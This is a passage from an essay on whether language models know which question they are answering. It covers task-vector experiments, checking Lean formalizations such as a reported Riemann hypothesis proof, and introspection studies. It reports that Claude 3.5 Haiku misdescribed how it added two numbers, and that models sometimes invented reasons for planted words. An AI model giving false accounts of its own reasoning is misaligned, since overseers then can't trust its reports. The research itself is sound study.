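4. The usual arguments against attributing mental states to language models don't show that they lack all states of this kind.
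5. So we have some reason to accept that they have such states.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with the word "plant". Biologists decided that kelp isn't a plant, although many people call it one, but they relied on ordinary usage to work out roughly which group of living things the word referred to. Grzankowski and colleagues don't extend the argument to consciousness or moral agency, which they think require much more. They also accept that people can be fooled, as some were by ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s.

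Someone could object that this conclusion is trivial, because language models will of course have beliefs if we define belief so that it requires very little. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that their undemanding definition picks out a real kind of mental state, even if human beliefs usually involve more. Searle would deny that this kind of state is mental, since he thinks a program could have the right internal states and understand nothing. People's willingness to say "it knows" can't settle that dispute, because both sides expect them to say it.

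The first premise is also open to doubt. When researchers ask directly, many people refuse to say that machines think or know, even if in everyday life they talk as if machines do. A defender could reply that everyday talk is a better guide to how we use the words, and Wittgenstein would probably have agreed that we should look at what people do with a word before asking their opinion of it. But there is an obvious reason people might talk this way about chatbots even if chatbots had no minds. Shevlin, who is also a co-author of *Deflating Deflationism*, says that companies deliberately design them to be humanlike. If a chatbot without beliefs would get people to talk in the same way, the talk is weak evidence that the chatbot has beliefs, though it may still be good evidence of what people mean by "belief".

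### Has anyone tested "knows what question it is answering"?

None of these studies asked people whether a machine knows what question it is answering, and a search found no other study that did. Livengood and Sytsma asked about thinking. Fierro and colleagues asked whether language models know things, without specifying what they might know. Shardlow and colleagues put "knows" in the same category as "writes" and "says".

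Their results don't carry over easily to knowing which question one is answering. Knowing that Berlin is the capital of Germany may require little more than a stable and accurate internal state, but knowing which question one is answering might also require a system to represent its own task, if those who think it takes self-reflection are right. So even someone who accepts Grzankowski and colleagues' argument for ordinary knowledge would need a further argument here.

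People sometimes talk about what a computer thinks it is being asked, especially when something goes wrong. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on the man's injured son, saying "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models gave this answer even when the user had changed the riddle so that the mother died. A frustrated user might naturally say, "It thinks I'm asking the old riddle." Many people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. They answer "two", though in the Bible Noah built the Ark. We might say that they misheard the question or weren't paying attention, but we wouldn't conclude that they never know what anyone is asking them.

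Researchers could study this kind of talk by following Livengood and Sytsma's advice to vary the details of a story and see which ones change people's answers. They could tell participants about a customer who asks a shop assistant and a chatbot how much carpet to buy for a room six metres by seven. In one version, both reply "42 square metres". In another, both first ask whether the room is L-shaped. If participants were more willing to say that either of them "knew what the customer wanted" when it asked about the shape, our ordinary use of that phrase would seem to depend on what something can do. If they said it only of the assistant, whatever the chatbot did, that would support Hacker's view of how we use the words.

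## Who matches the question to a procedure when the machine takes plain language?

A customer can ask a chatbot how much carpet to buy without telling it to multiply. The language model receives the question in words and chooses or writes a procedure, so it does some of the matching between question and program that a calculator's user has to do alone.

### From a word problem to a program

Suppose a teacher types this message: "We're taking 115 pupils and 9 teachers to a museum 40 miles away. Each coach has 52 seats. How many coaches should I book?" A model that can run code might write a short program in the language Python:

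    import math
    people = 115 + 9
    coaches = math.ceil(people / 52)
    print(coaches)

The program divides 124 by 52 to get about 2.4, rounds this up with "ceil", and prints 3. To write this program, the model had to add the teachers to the pupils, ignore the 40 miles, and round up because nobody can book part of a coach. With a calculator, the teacher would have had to do all of this.

| Step | With a calculator | With a language model |
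|---|---|---|
| Have a question | Person | Person |
| Decide which facts matter | Person | Machine |
| Pick or write the procedure | Person | Machine |
| Encode the inputs | Person | Machine |
| Run the procedure | Machine | Machine |
| Turn the output into a reply | Person | Machine |
| Decide whether the reply meets the need | Person | Person |

Unlike the calculator, the language model can respond differently to two questions about the same numbers. If the teacher instead asks how many coaches the party would fill completely, the model should round down and print 2.

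Some differences between questions still don't appear in what the user types. Another teacher might copy the message word for word to find out whether the chatbot rounds up. The model could write the same program for both teachers, just as Pruss's program ran the same way for someone who only wanted to test the Enter key.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, says that people can now talk to computers and have their questions answered, though he doesn't think we can trust the answers. In a footnote, he quotes a Facebook post by Rachel Meredith Kadel, who suggests that whatever people type, they are really asking the model what a response to it would sound like. This may be a fair description of how developers first train a model, but the model could also be answering the question people typed. A pupil in an exam may try to write what a good answer would look like, and work out the sum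 to do it.

A sceptic has a better reply, which is that changing the input also changes what a calculator does. If someone presses the plus key instead of the multiplication key, it adds. Perhaps the teacher's words are only a much larger set of keys. To see whether they are more than that, we have to look at what happens inside the model between the words and the answer.

### The task vector experiments

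In 2023 two groups of researchers found internal states that seem to encode which task a language model is doing. Both relied on the model's ability to learn a task from a few examples. If someone types "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model continues with "Yellow", though nobody has told it to name colours.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model first works out the task and then applies it to the last word. A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer its activity at a given point in the text is a long list of numbers, or vector. The experiment went like this:

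1. Give the model the examples with an unrelated word at the end, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Record the activity at the last arrow, partway through the layers. This is the task vector.
3. Start again with only "Corn →" and no examples.
4. At the same layer, replace the activity at the arrow with the recorded vector.
5. See whether the model says "Yellow".

The researchers used "Plum" in the first run so that the vector couldn't contain the answer for corn. They tested seven models on 18 tasks, including translating words and naming capital cities. With the vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. With neither the vector nor the examples, they reached only 10 to 20%.

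Hendel and colleagues also gave a model examples of one task while inserting the vector for another. Without the vector, the model's accuracy on the task in the examples is in the first column of figures. With it, the model's accuracy on the other task is in the second.

| Task in the examples | Task of the vector | Nothing inserted: task in the examples | Vector inserted: task of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
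| Give the next letter | Change to a capital | 92% | 77% |
| Give the last item in a list | Give the first item | 95% | 78% |
| Change to the past tense | Change to the "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly performed the task the vector encoded, even though the examples it was given showed a different task. In this respect the vector is like the note that specified which operation the adding program should carry out. If the vector had been only a by-product of the task, replacing it should have made no difference.

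Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in the model's attention heads, which move information from one point in the text to another. They gave the model examples with the answers shuffled, so that it couldn't tell what the task was. Then they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on unshuffled examples, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. In GPT-J, a small model from 2021, they chose the 10 heads with the largest effect and called the sum of their average outputs a function vector.

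GPT-J gave the intended answer 5.5% of the time, averaged over six tasks, when it was given a word without any examples. Adding the function vector for the task raised this to 57.5%. For Llama 2, a larger model, the figure rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests used only words that the model got right when it had ten examples, so the figures are shares of what the model could already do.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. One prompt was "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with some word in place of x. On its own, GPT-J almost never continued with the opposite of the word, but with the vector for opposites it did so 68% of the time. Todd and colleagues stress that the vector only triggers a procedure in the later layers, and that those layers find the opposite.

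### What later experiments changed

In these experiments the model has to infer the task from examples, but people usually say what they want. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In the best models, adding these vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%, so the 2023 results weren't limited to examples.

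But the models mostly used different heads for instructions and examples. Of the 20 most important heads for each, only 7 were the same in the smaller models and 4 in the larger ones. This is evidence against a single state that represents "naming capitals" however the user asks for it. A person who understood the question would recognise it in both forms. The models may do this too, since they give the same answers, but the function vectors don't show it.

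Which heads researchers find also depends on the method they use. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads whose activity on a task departs most from their predicted average. These heads also yield working function vectors, but on a set of language tasks the two methods had only two of ten heads in common. So the finding that something in the model carries the task has held up better than any claim about exactly where it is.

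*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied when the task vector appears. Across 14 simple tasks, a small program could identify the task from the model's activity at almost any point in the text. However, putting that activity into a fresh copy of the model could make the copy do the task only if the activity came from certain points, mainly the colon just before an answer.

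The difference matters for the self-reflection view, which requires a representation that guides what the system does. Most of the time, nothing else in the program seemed to use the information that Li and colleagues could read off. The state that did guide the model came and went. A host who is adding up guests can say what they are doing whenever someone interrupts, but it isn't clear that such a short-lived state would let the model do anything similar.

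Two of the 14 tasks were harder to transfer: counting how many of three things were fruit, and counting how many were colours. Vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples gave, so most of what the model had learned about counting wasn't in the vector. More complicated tasks, such as those with several steps, also relied on states spread over more of the text. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers the explanation that a task vector works like one combined example. If so, it should fail when a task is too complex for a single example to sum up.

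These experiments used open models much smaller than the ones that now prove theorems. A model that writes pages of reasoning before it answers can keep a description of its task in that text and may depend less on any one vector.

### Ambiguous tasks and missing facts

Examples can leave the task open. The pair "PARIS → PARIS" might be a case of copying a word or of putting it into capitals, whereas "rome → ROME" can't be copying. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, gave models two ambiguous examples for every clear one. They had already found that the function vector for a whole prompt is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for its examples:

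v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

With ambiguous prompts, the heads attended more to the examples that clearly distinguished one task from another, and this preference grew when the model could compare examples. The comparison also improved the resulting vector.

Even the clear examples are clear only relative to the alternatives the researchers considered, because Kripke's quus problem applies to capital letters as much as to sums. But it applies to people too, so it is not a special objection to machines.

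Choosing between tasks is different from noticing that one doesn't know which task someone has in mind. Suppose the secretary of a football club writes, "We have 30 players and each coach can take 12. How many coaches do we need?" The answer is three whether the coaches are buses or trainers. A chatbot that replies "three" is correct, but its reply doesn't show which question it thought it was answering or whether it noticed that there were two. If it adds that there should be room for the kit bags, it seems to have read "coaches" as buses.

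If the chatbot asked "Do you mean buses or trainers?", that would be better evidence that it had noticed both meanings of "coach", though a programmer could write a rule that asks this whenever the word appears. We would learn more from whether the chatbot asks when the difference matters and not otherwise. It needn't ask if the secretary only wants the number, but it should ask before making a booking.

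Leaving out a fact is a similar test. If the teacher doesn't say how many seats a coach has, the model should ask instead of guessing. A calculator also needs a second number to finish a division, but it will accept any number. A model can also fail by noticing too little. When a user changed the story in the riddle about the surgeon, some models still gave the traditional answer. They seem to have matched the words to the familiar riddle instead of the question on the screen. They could make this mistake only because the machine now does some of the matching.

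### Does a task vector amount to knowing the question?

Hauser's calculator, Cal, has a state that selects an operation. When someone presses 6 and then the multiplication key, Cal has to store the instruction to multiply until it gets the second number. A language model also has a state that selects the task, but that state comes about differently. Cal's user chooses the operation by pressing a key that stands for it, whereas the model has to infer from examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" that the task is about colours.

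A sceptic such as Searle can accept all this and say that a task vector is one more mechanism that people interpret. The researchers named one vector "antonym" and another "country to capital", but the model contains only lists of numbers. When Hendel and colleagues converted the vector for capitals into words, the most likely ones included "Paris", "its" and "capital", but the sceptic will say that these are only more symbols.

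The names aren't arbitrary, though. Anyone who called the antonym vector "English to French" would make wrong predictions about what the model does when the vector is inserted. People therefore can't read the vector in any way they like, because the facts about the model favour one reading among the tasks the researchers tested. A sceptic can still doubt whether the model's words mean anything to it.

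A more serious limit seems to be that the vector in these experiments encodes how to get from one word to another, such as from a country to its capital, but not why anybody wants the capital. A pupil doing homework and a traveller booking a flight could type the same examples and produce the same vector. So the experiments are good evidence that a model can represent a narrow question of its own, such as "What is the capital of Egypt?", which is already more than Pruss would allow. They aren't evidence that it represents the user's wider purpose.

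### What a proof checker leaves to people

When a model gets the number of coaches wrong, the teacher may notice, because 1 or 200 would be an odd number to book. Mathematicians often have no such sense of what the answer should be, so they increasingly rely on formal proofs, in which a computer checks every step. Someone first has to formalize the question, which means turning it into an exact statement that a program can work on.

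People used to translate proofs into formal language by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI can now read a paper and write the formal version. Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A machine can now produce both a proof and its formal version from a question in ordinary mathematical language.

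A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't tell whether the statement says what people meant to ask. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example in Lean, the formal language that most mathematicians prefer. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

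when n is 3 or more. It is natural to write this in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers a, b and c. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it without complaint, because it is a perfectly good statement of something else.

Nobody could prove that version, so anyone who tried would soon discover the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If someone restricted the theorem to exponents divisible by 4, a checker would accept a proof that mathematicians have had since the seventeenth century, and its output, "proof valid", would be the same as for the full theorem.

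### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, written ζ, whose zeros are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof has about 17 million lines, and nobody could have read it in a day. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified that it was correct on four grounds:

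- The formal statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people had run it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent programs compared the theorem in Alpöge's files with Mathlib's statement and found that they were exactly the same.
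- The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Computers established everything on this list except the first item. For the third item, which is easy to confuse with the first, the two programs compared one formal statement with another. No program compared Mathlib's statement with what Bernhard Riemann had in mind in 1859.

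*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) covers both whether the proof is valid and whether its theorems state the intended hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran every file through Lean's own checker again. A second, independently written checker went through the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems rely on. None of these checks found an error. He also reproduced the five main theorems as they appear in Lean and explained why they express what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis and its generalization. Rubinstein used Claude, which is also credited with the proof, to run the checks, but the verdicts came from the proof checkers, and he published the scripts so that others could repeat them.

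The statement that people had to judge is short. For every complex number s, it says:

If ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains what each condition does. The function is zero at −2, −4 and the other negative even numbers, so without the first condition the statement would be false. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes a point where ζ has no value in mathematics. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so Mathlib's ζ has a mathematically meaningless value at 1. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report that their first formal statement overlooked this. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed it out.

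If the meaningless value had been 0, then s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value is actually about −0.977, so the condition makes no difference, which Lean can prove. But noticing the possible problem took people who knew what the hypothesis was about. Similarly, Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* omits one extension of the hypothesis because the function available in Mathlib would have had zeros that the real one lacks.

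The words of the statement don't settle its meaning either, because "riemannZeta" means whatever the underlying library defines it to mean. If someone had changed that definition, the same line of text could have stated a different theorem, just as "115" is a different number in base 13 than in base 10. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) therefore records a comparison of the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build with the official copies, which were identical.

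Mathematicians now know what the question was and that the answer is yes, but few if any can yet follow the whole proof. Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide the same week, but it leaves thirteen steps to the Lean code. Rapaport, with his spreadsheet, had the procedure but did not know what question it answered.

### How often the formal statement is a different one

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check, because it had been in Mathlib for some time and fits on one line. Xena describes harder cases. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of new definitions. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

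He thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that the AI proved it. This makes sense for a theorem that says a list is complete. If one of the groups on the list were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. The argument doesn't work for a statement that is too weak.

The same post counts mismatches in the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the results, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. The 13% is roughly how often a reader would be wrong to assume that a result with Lean code had its main theorem checked. It isn't a rate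 of failed attempts, because OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems. The count also leaves out statements that look like the main theorem but differ in some detail, which are harder to find.

A mismatch can also lie in a proof's intermediate results. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that Anthropic's final statement was correct, including its requirement that the numbers be positive, but that some intermediate results covered only special cases of the theorems in the source papers. This does not undermine Fermat's Last Theorem, but it would matter to someone who mistook one of those results for the full theorem and used it to answer another question.

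Asher made these comparisons with the help of two AI agents. One compared the papers with the code, and the other checked the first one's report for mistakes. So judging whether a formal statement matches a question may not be a job that only people can do. Language models may be able to do it, even though proof checkers can't. If a model could reliably explain why allowing 0 makes the natural version of Fermat's theorem false, and catch similar mistakes in statements nobody had discussed before, that would be much better evidence that it understood the question than a valid proof. People would still have to decide how far to trust it, as they do with a human expert.

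### The person and the machine together

When the work is divided like this, it may be a mistake to ask whether the person or the machine knows the question. Jochen Szangolies proposes treating computers as extensions of their users' minds. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a related argument in 1998. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argued that he already believed the museum was at that address before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

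Applied to computers, the proposal explains the calculator well. If the person and machine answer the question together, there is a fact about which question they are answering, because a calculator and someone measuring a floor make a different pair from a calculator and a shopkeeper. The proposal also suits the Riemann hypothesis, where no single mathematician has the whole proof in mind.

The main difficulty with this proposal is that the pair seems to know the question only because the person does. Someone measuring curtains with a tape measure knows what they are measuring, and we learn nothing about the tape measure by saying that it and the person know this together. The person already has the knowledge, unlike the man in the Chinese room, who doesn't understand Chinese. On this reading, the proposal agrees with the instrument view about everything except where to draw the boundary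 of the mind.

Language models make the difficulty worse because, unlike Otto's notebook, they can take a question differently from the person who asked it. Suppose the teacher wants to know how many coaches to book, but the model takes the question to be how many the party would completely fill, and replies "2", which leaves 20 people without a seat. If the teacher and the model together were answering the teacher's question, then the teacher's intention settled which question it was, and the model was an instrument that went wrong. If how the model took the question also counts, then the model helped settle which question it was, and we must again ask what the model knew.

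## What tests of machine self-knowledge have found

Language models are trained on text full of people describing their own thoughts, so a model asked what it was doing can produce a plausible account whether or not it is true. Researchers therefore compare the model's account with something they have measured or changed inside it.

### A right answer with a wrong explanation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the model with parts that are easier to interpret, traced how these parts affected one another, and tested the results by altering activity in the original model. They found that the model uses two routes at the same time. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other works out only the last digit, using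 a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two routes give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same routes as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them internally. If so, it would have described carrying the 1 no matter how it had actually done the sum.

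This is the clearest case of a model that gets an answer right and misdescribes how it got there. The model still correctly described the task, which was to add 36 and 59, so its mistake about the method doesn't show that it didn't know the question. The dinner host, similarly, didn't need to know how their brain added to know what question they were answering.

In the same study, the part of the model that handles 6 and 9 also became active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of *Polymer*, a journal founded in 1960. To predict the year of publication, the model in effect added 36 to 1959 and got 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model used some of the same machinery to answer two different questions, as a calculator does for a floor and a bill. Unlike the calculator, the model also had parts that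 were active only for the reference, which represent when a journal began. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model works out that a reference calls for addition.

### Knowing what it knows

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested whether language models are well calibrated about their own answers. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), the larger models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the options came in a suitable format. Researchers could also train a model to predict whether it knew an answer.

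A model might judge whether it can answer a question just by recognising familiar topics. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that some of the model's activity pushes it to decline by default, and that a familiar name suppresses this activity. When they artificially switched on the signal for a known answer, the model said that Batkin plays chess. So this signal is separate from the answer itself. The signal carries some information about the model's limits, but a name that is familiar for some other reason can trigger it by mistake.

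### Predicting its own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in imagined situations, and trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model predicted itself better than the second model did. This suggests that the first model had some information that its past behaviour didn't reveal.

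The model could have used this information without observing itself. Someone can predict whether they would laugh at a joke by listening to it, and a model might run through the imagined task and report the result. Song and colleagues give another explanation, which Lindsey also discusses: a model predicts another model better when the two are similar, and it is most similar to itself. In their tests, Song and colleagues found that models predicted themselves no better than this similarity would explain.

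Predicting an answer is also different from knowing what question it answers. If Rapaport had tried his spreadsheet formula before, he could have predicted that it would give 12 for 5 and 7 without knowing that it was adding them.

### Describing what it has learned

Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky choices, and found that the models could describe these new tendencies when asked (*Tell me about yourself*, 2025). *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) cites this as a case of models describing themselves without being specially trained to.

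A model that says it likes risk could be making a lucky guess, so later researchers used preferences that nobody could guess. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained the open model Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. One of them was Gregor Samsa, who was choosing a washing machine. Each character had random hidden weights for five features, such as noise and price, and preferred whichever product had the higher score:

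score = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + p₄x₄ + p₅x₅.

Here each x is a product feature scaled from 0 to 1, and each p is the weight the character gives that feature. The training data included each character's choices but not the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the model to state the weights, and compared its answers with the weights that best explained its choices.

| Stage of training | How well its choices matched the hidden weights | How well its reports matched its choices |
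|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

These figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The model could choose well long before it could report what its choices depended on, and it learned to report this without being trained to describe its choices. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately.

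Atkinson and colleagues also looked for the cause of the accurate reports. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new character, so that both models in a pair chose well but only one reported accurately. They measured which parts of each model mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two sets of parts were more alike in the models that reported accurately (average similarity 0.34, versus 0.08 in the others). This is close to the causal connection that Smith wanted between a self-description and the system it describes.

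But the model may have learned about Gregor Samsa rather than about itself. If it had learned that Samsa hates noise, it could use this fact both to choose his washing machine and to describe his tastes, as a novelist could. Even so, its account of why it chose one machine over another would be true, and for the right reason, unlike its account of carrying the 1.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey, who also led the addition study, tested whether models could notice a change that nobody had mentioned in the text. The experiment went roughly like this:

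1. Record the model's activity when someone asks it about bread, and subtract its average activity when someone asks about other things. The difference is a vector that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activity and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought, while adding the vector to its activity.
4. Count a success only if the model says it has noticed something before it mentions bread, and then names bread or something close to it.

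The order in the last step matters because a model that had already started writing about bread could infer from its own words that something was wrong.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

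Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on whether a model knows what it was trying to do. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. If he had also planted the concept of bread in the model's internal activity before that reply, it more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. The simplest explanation is that the model checks how well the word fits that state, which requires some access to the state but not an understanding of why it was replying.

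### Replications and failures in 2026

Outside researchers can't inject anything into Claude, so they have repeated the experiment on open models. Lederman and Mahowald tested two large ones, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Excluding garbled and off-topic replies, Qwen noticed up to 54% of injections and Llama up to 32%, depending on where in the model the researchers made them. Neither model claimed to notice an injection when there was none. But they named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and when Qwen named a wrong one, it said "apple" in 75% of cases. The models seem to detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

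Some of these reports may also come from a tendency to say yes to strange questions. At one setting, the injections led Qwen to answer yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often when asked whether it detected a thought injected into itself, so this tendency probably explains only part of the result.

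*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects injections. Some parts of the model respond to an injection and suppress other parts that would make it answer no. The ability seems to depend on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, the model reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Later training may also hide the ability by teaching models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the model's tendency to refuse requests, it detected 64% of injections instead of 11%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%.

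The wording of the question can matter just as much. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B early in a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked the model whether it had happened. The chance of a yes was 0.3%, barely higher than the 0.2% without an injection. After the model had read a document about how a model might detect an injection, the chance was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate. Qwen did about as well when the researchers wrongly described the injection as a change to its weights as when they described it correctly, so it apparently couldn't tell what they had done to it.

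Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may only be detecting that something is odd. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported the concept as an injected thought. When given a choice between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models still couldn't reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts. A simple rule could detect that something is odd by printing "my activity has changed" whenever a number in the model rose above some level. Singh and colleagues compare what the models lack to reflection in programming languages such as Smith's 3-Lisp.

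Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting a change in one's own state is a kind of introspection, as long as the report depends on the change in the right way. They gave three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, the harder task of identifying which of ten words the researchers had injected a concept at. The models were right 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% by chance. A few attention heads helped to determine which position the model reported. When the researchers made these heads attend to a different position, the models most often reported that position instead. This is good evidence that the reports depend on the model's internal state. But a system can locate a change without understanding it, as a burglar alarm does when it shows which window someone has opened.

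In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found no sign that eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters could report when he had altered them. In over 78,000 measurements, he altered the models in various ways and asked them about it. Given one altered run and one unaltered run, we could use the models' reports to pick the altered one 50.07% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Yet the information was present in the two models he checked most carefully, where a simple program that read their internal activity could tell whether he had altered them 75% and 96% of the time. A model that researchers had trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly.

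Zou and colleagues' models did better than Ferrara's, but size can't explain the difference, because they were no larger than some of his. One likely reason is that Zou and colleagues first searched for the settings and concepts that worked best. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that such choices can make a large difference. They altered the open model OLMo 3 32B while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence it had been reading when they made the change. The model was right 90% of the time when they altered the first layer, but 38% when they altered a layer slightly later. A failure at one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

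Rubin and colleagues also give a reason not to be too impressed when a model succeeds. A simple program could find the altered sentence from the model's activity 99% of the time. Even before the model had any training, the program was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. A change leaves traces that are easy to detect, so a model that reports where the change was made may not be able to report anything else about itself.

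None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so current models might do better. But even a model that notices the concept of bread does not necessarily know which question it is answering, just as a person can notice that a song is stuck in their head without knowing what someone has just asked them.

### What an observer couldn't know

You can know that you are hungry without looking in a mirror or listening to your stomach, while other people have to go by signs such as these. Philosophers call this privileged access. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give two conditions for a language model to have it in a strict sense:

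- An observer who knows only the model's input and output can't reliably work out the fact in question.
- The model can, because its internal states contain the information.

The observer here has only the transcript. An engineer who can read the model's activity may know the fact better than the model does, as in Ferrara's experiment. That is no objection, because a brain scanner might also detect hunger in someone who knows they are hungry.

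In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan discuss a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly judged its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. They were willing to call this introspection in a thin sense. Song and colleagues objected that the model was only judging the style of the sentence. As Aoki and colleagues describe Song's results, a model generally said its temperature was high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting. Another model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well.

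Singh and colleagues made a similar objection to experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activity. Simple programs given only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the researchers chose labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance.

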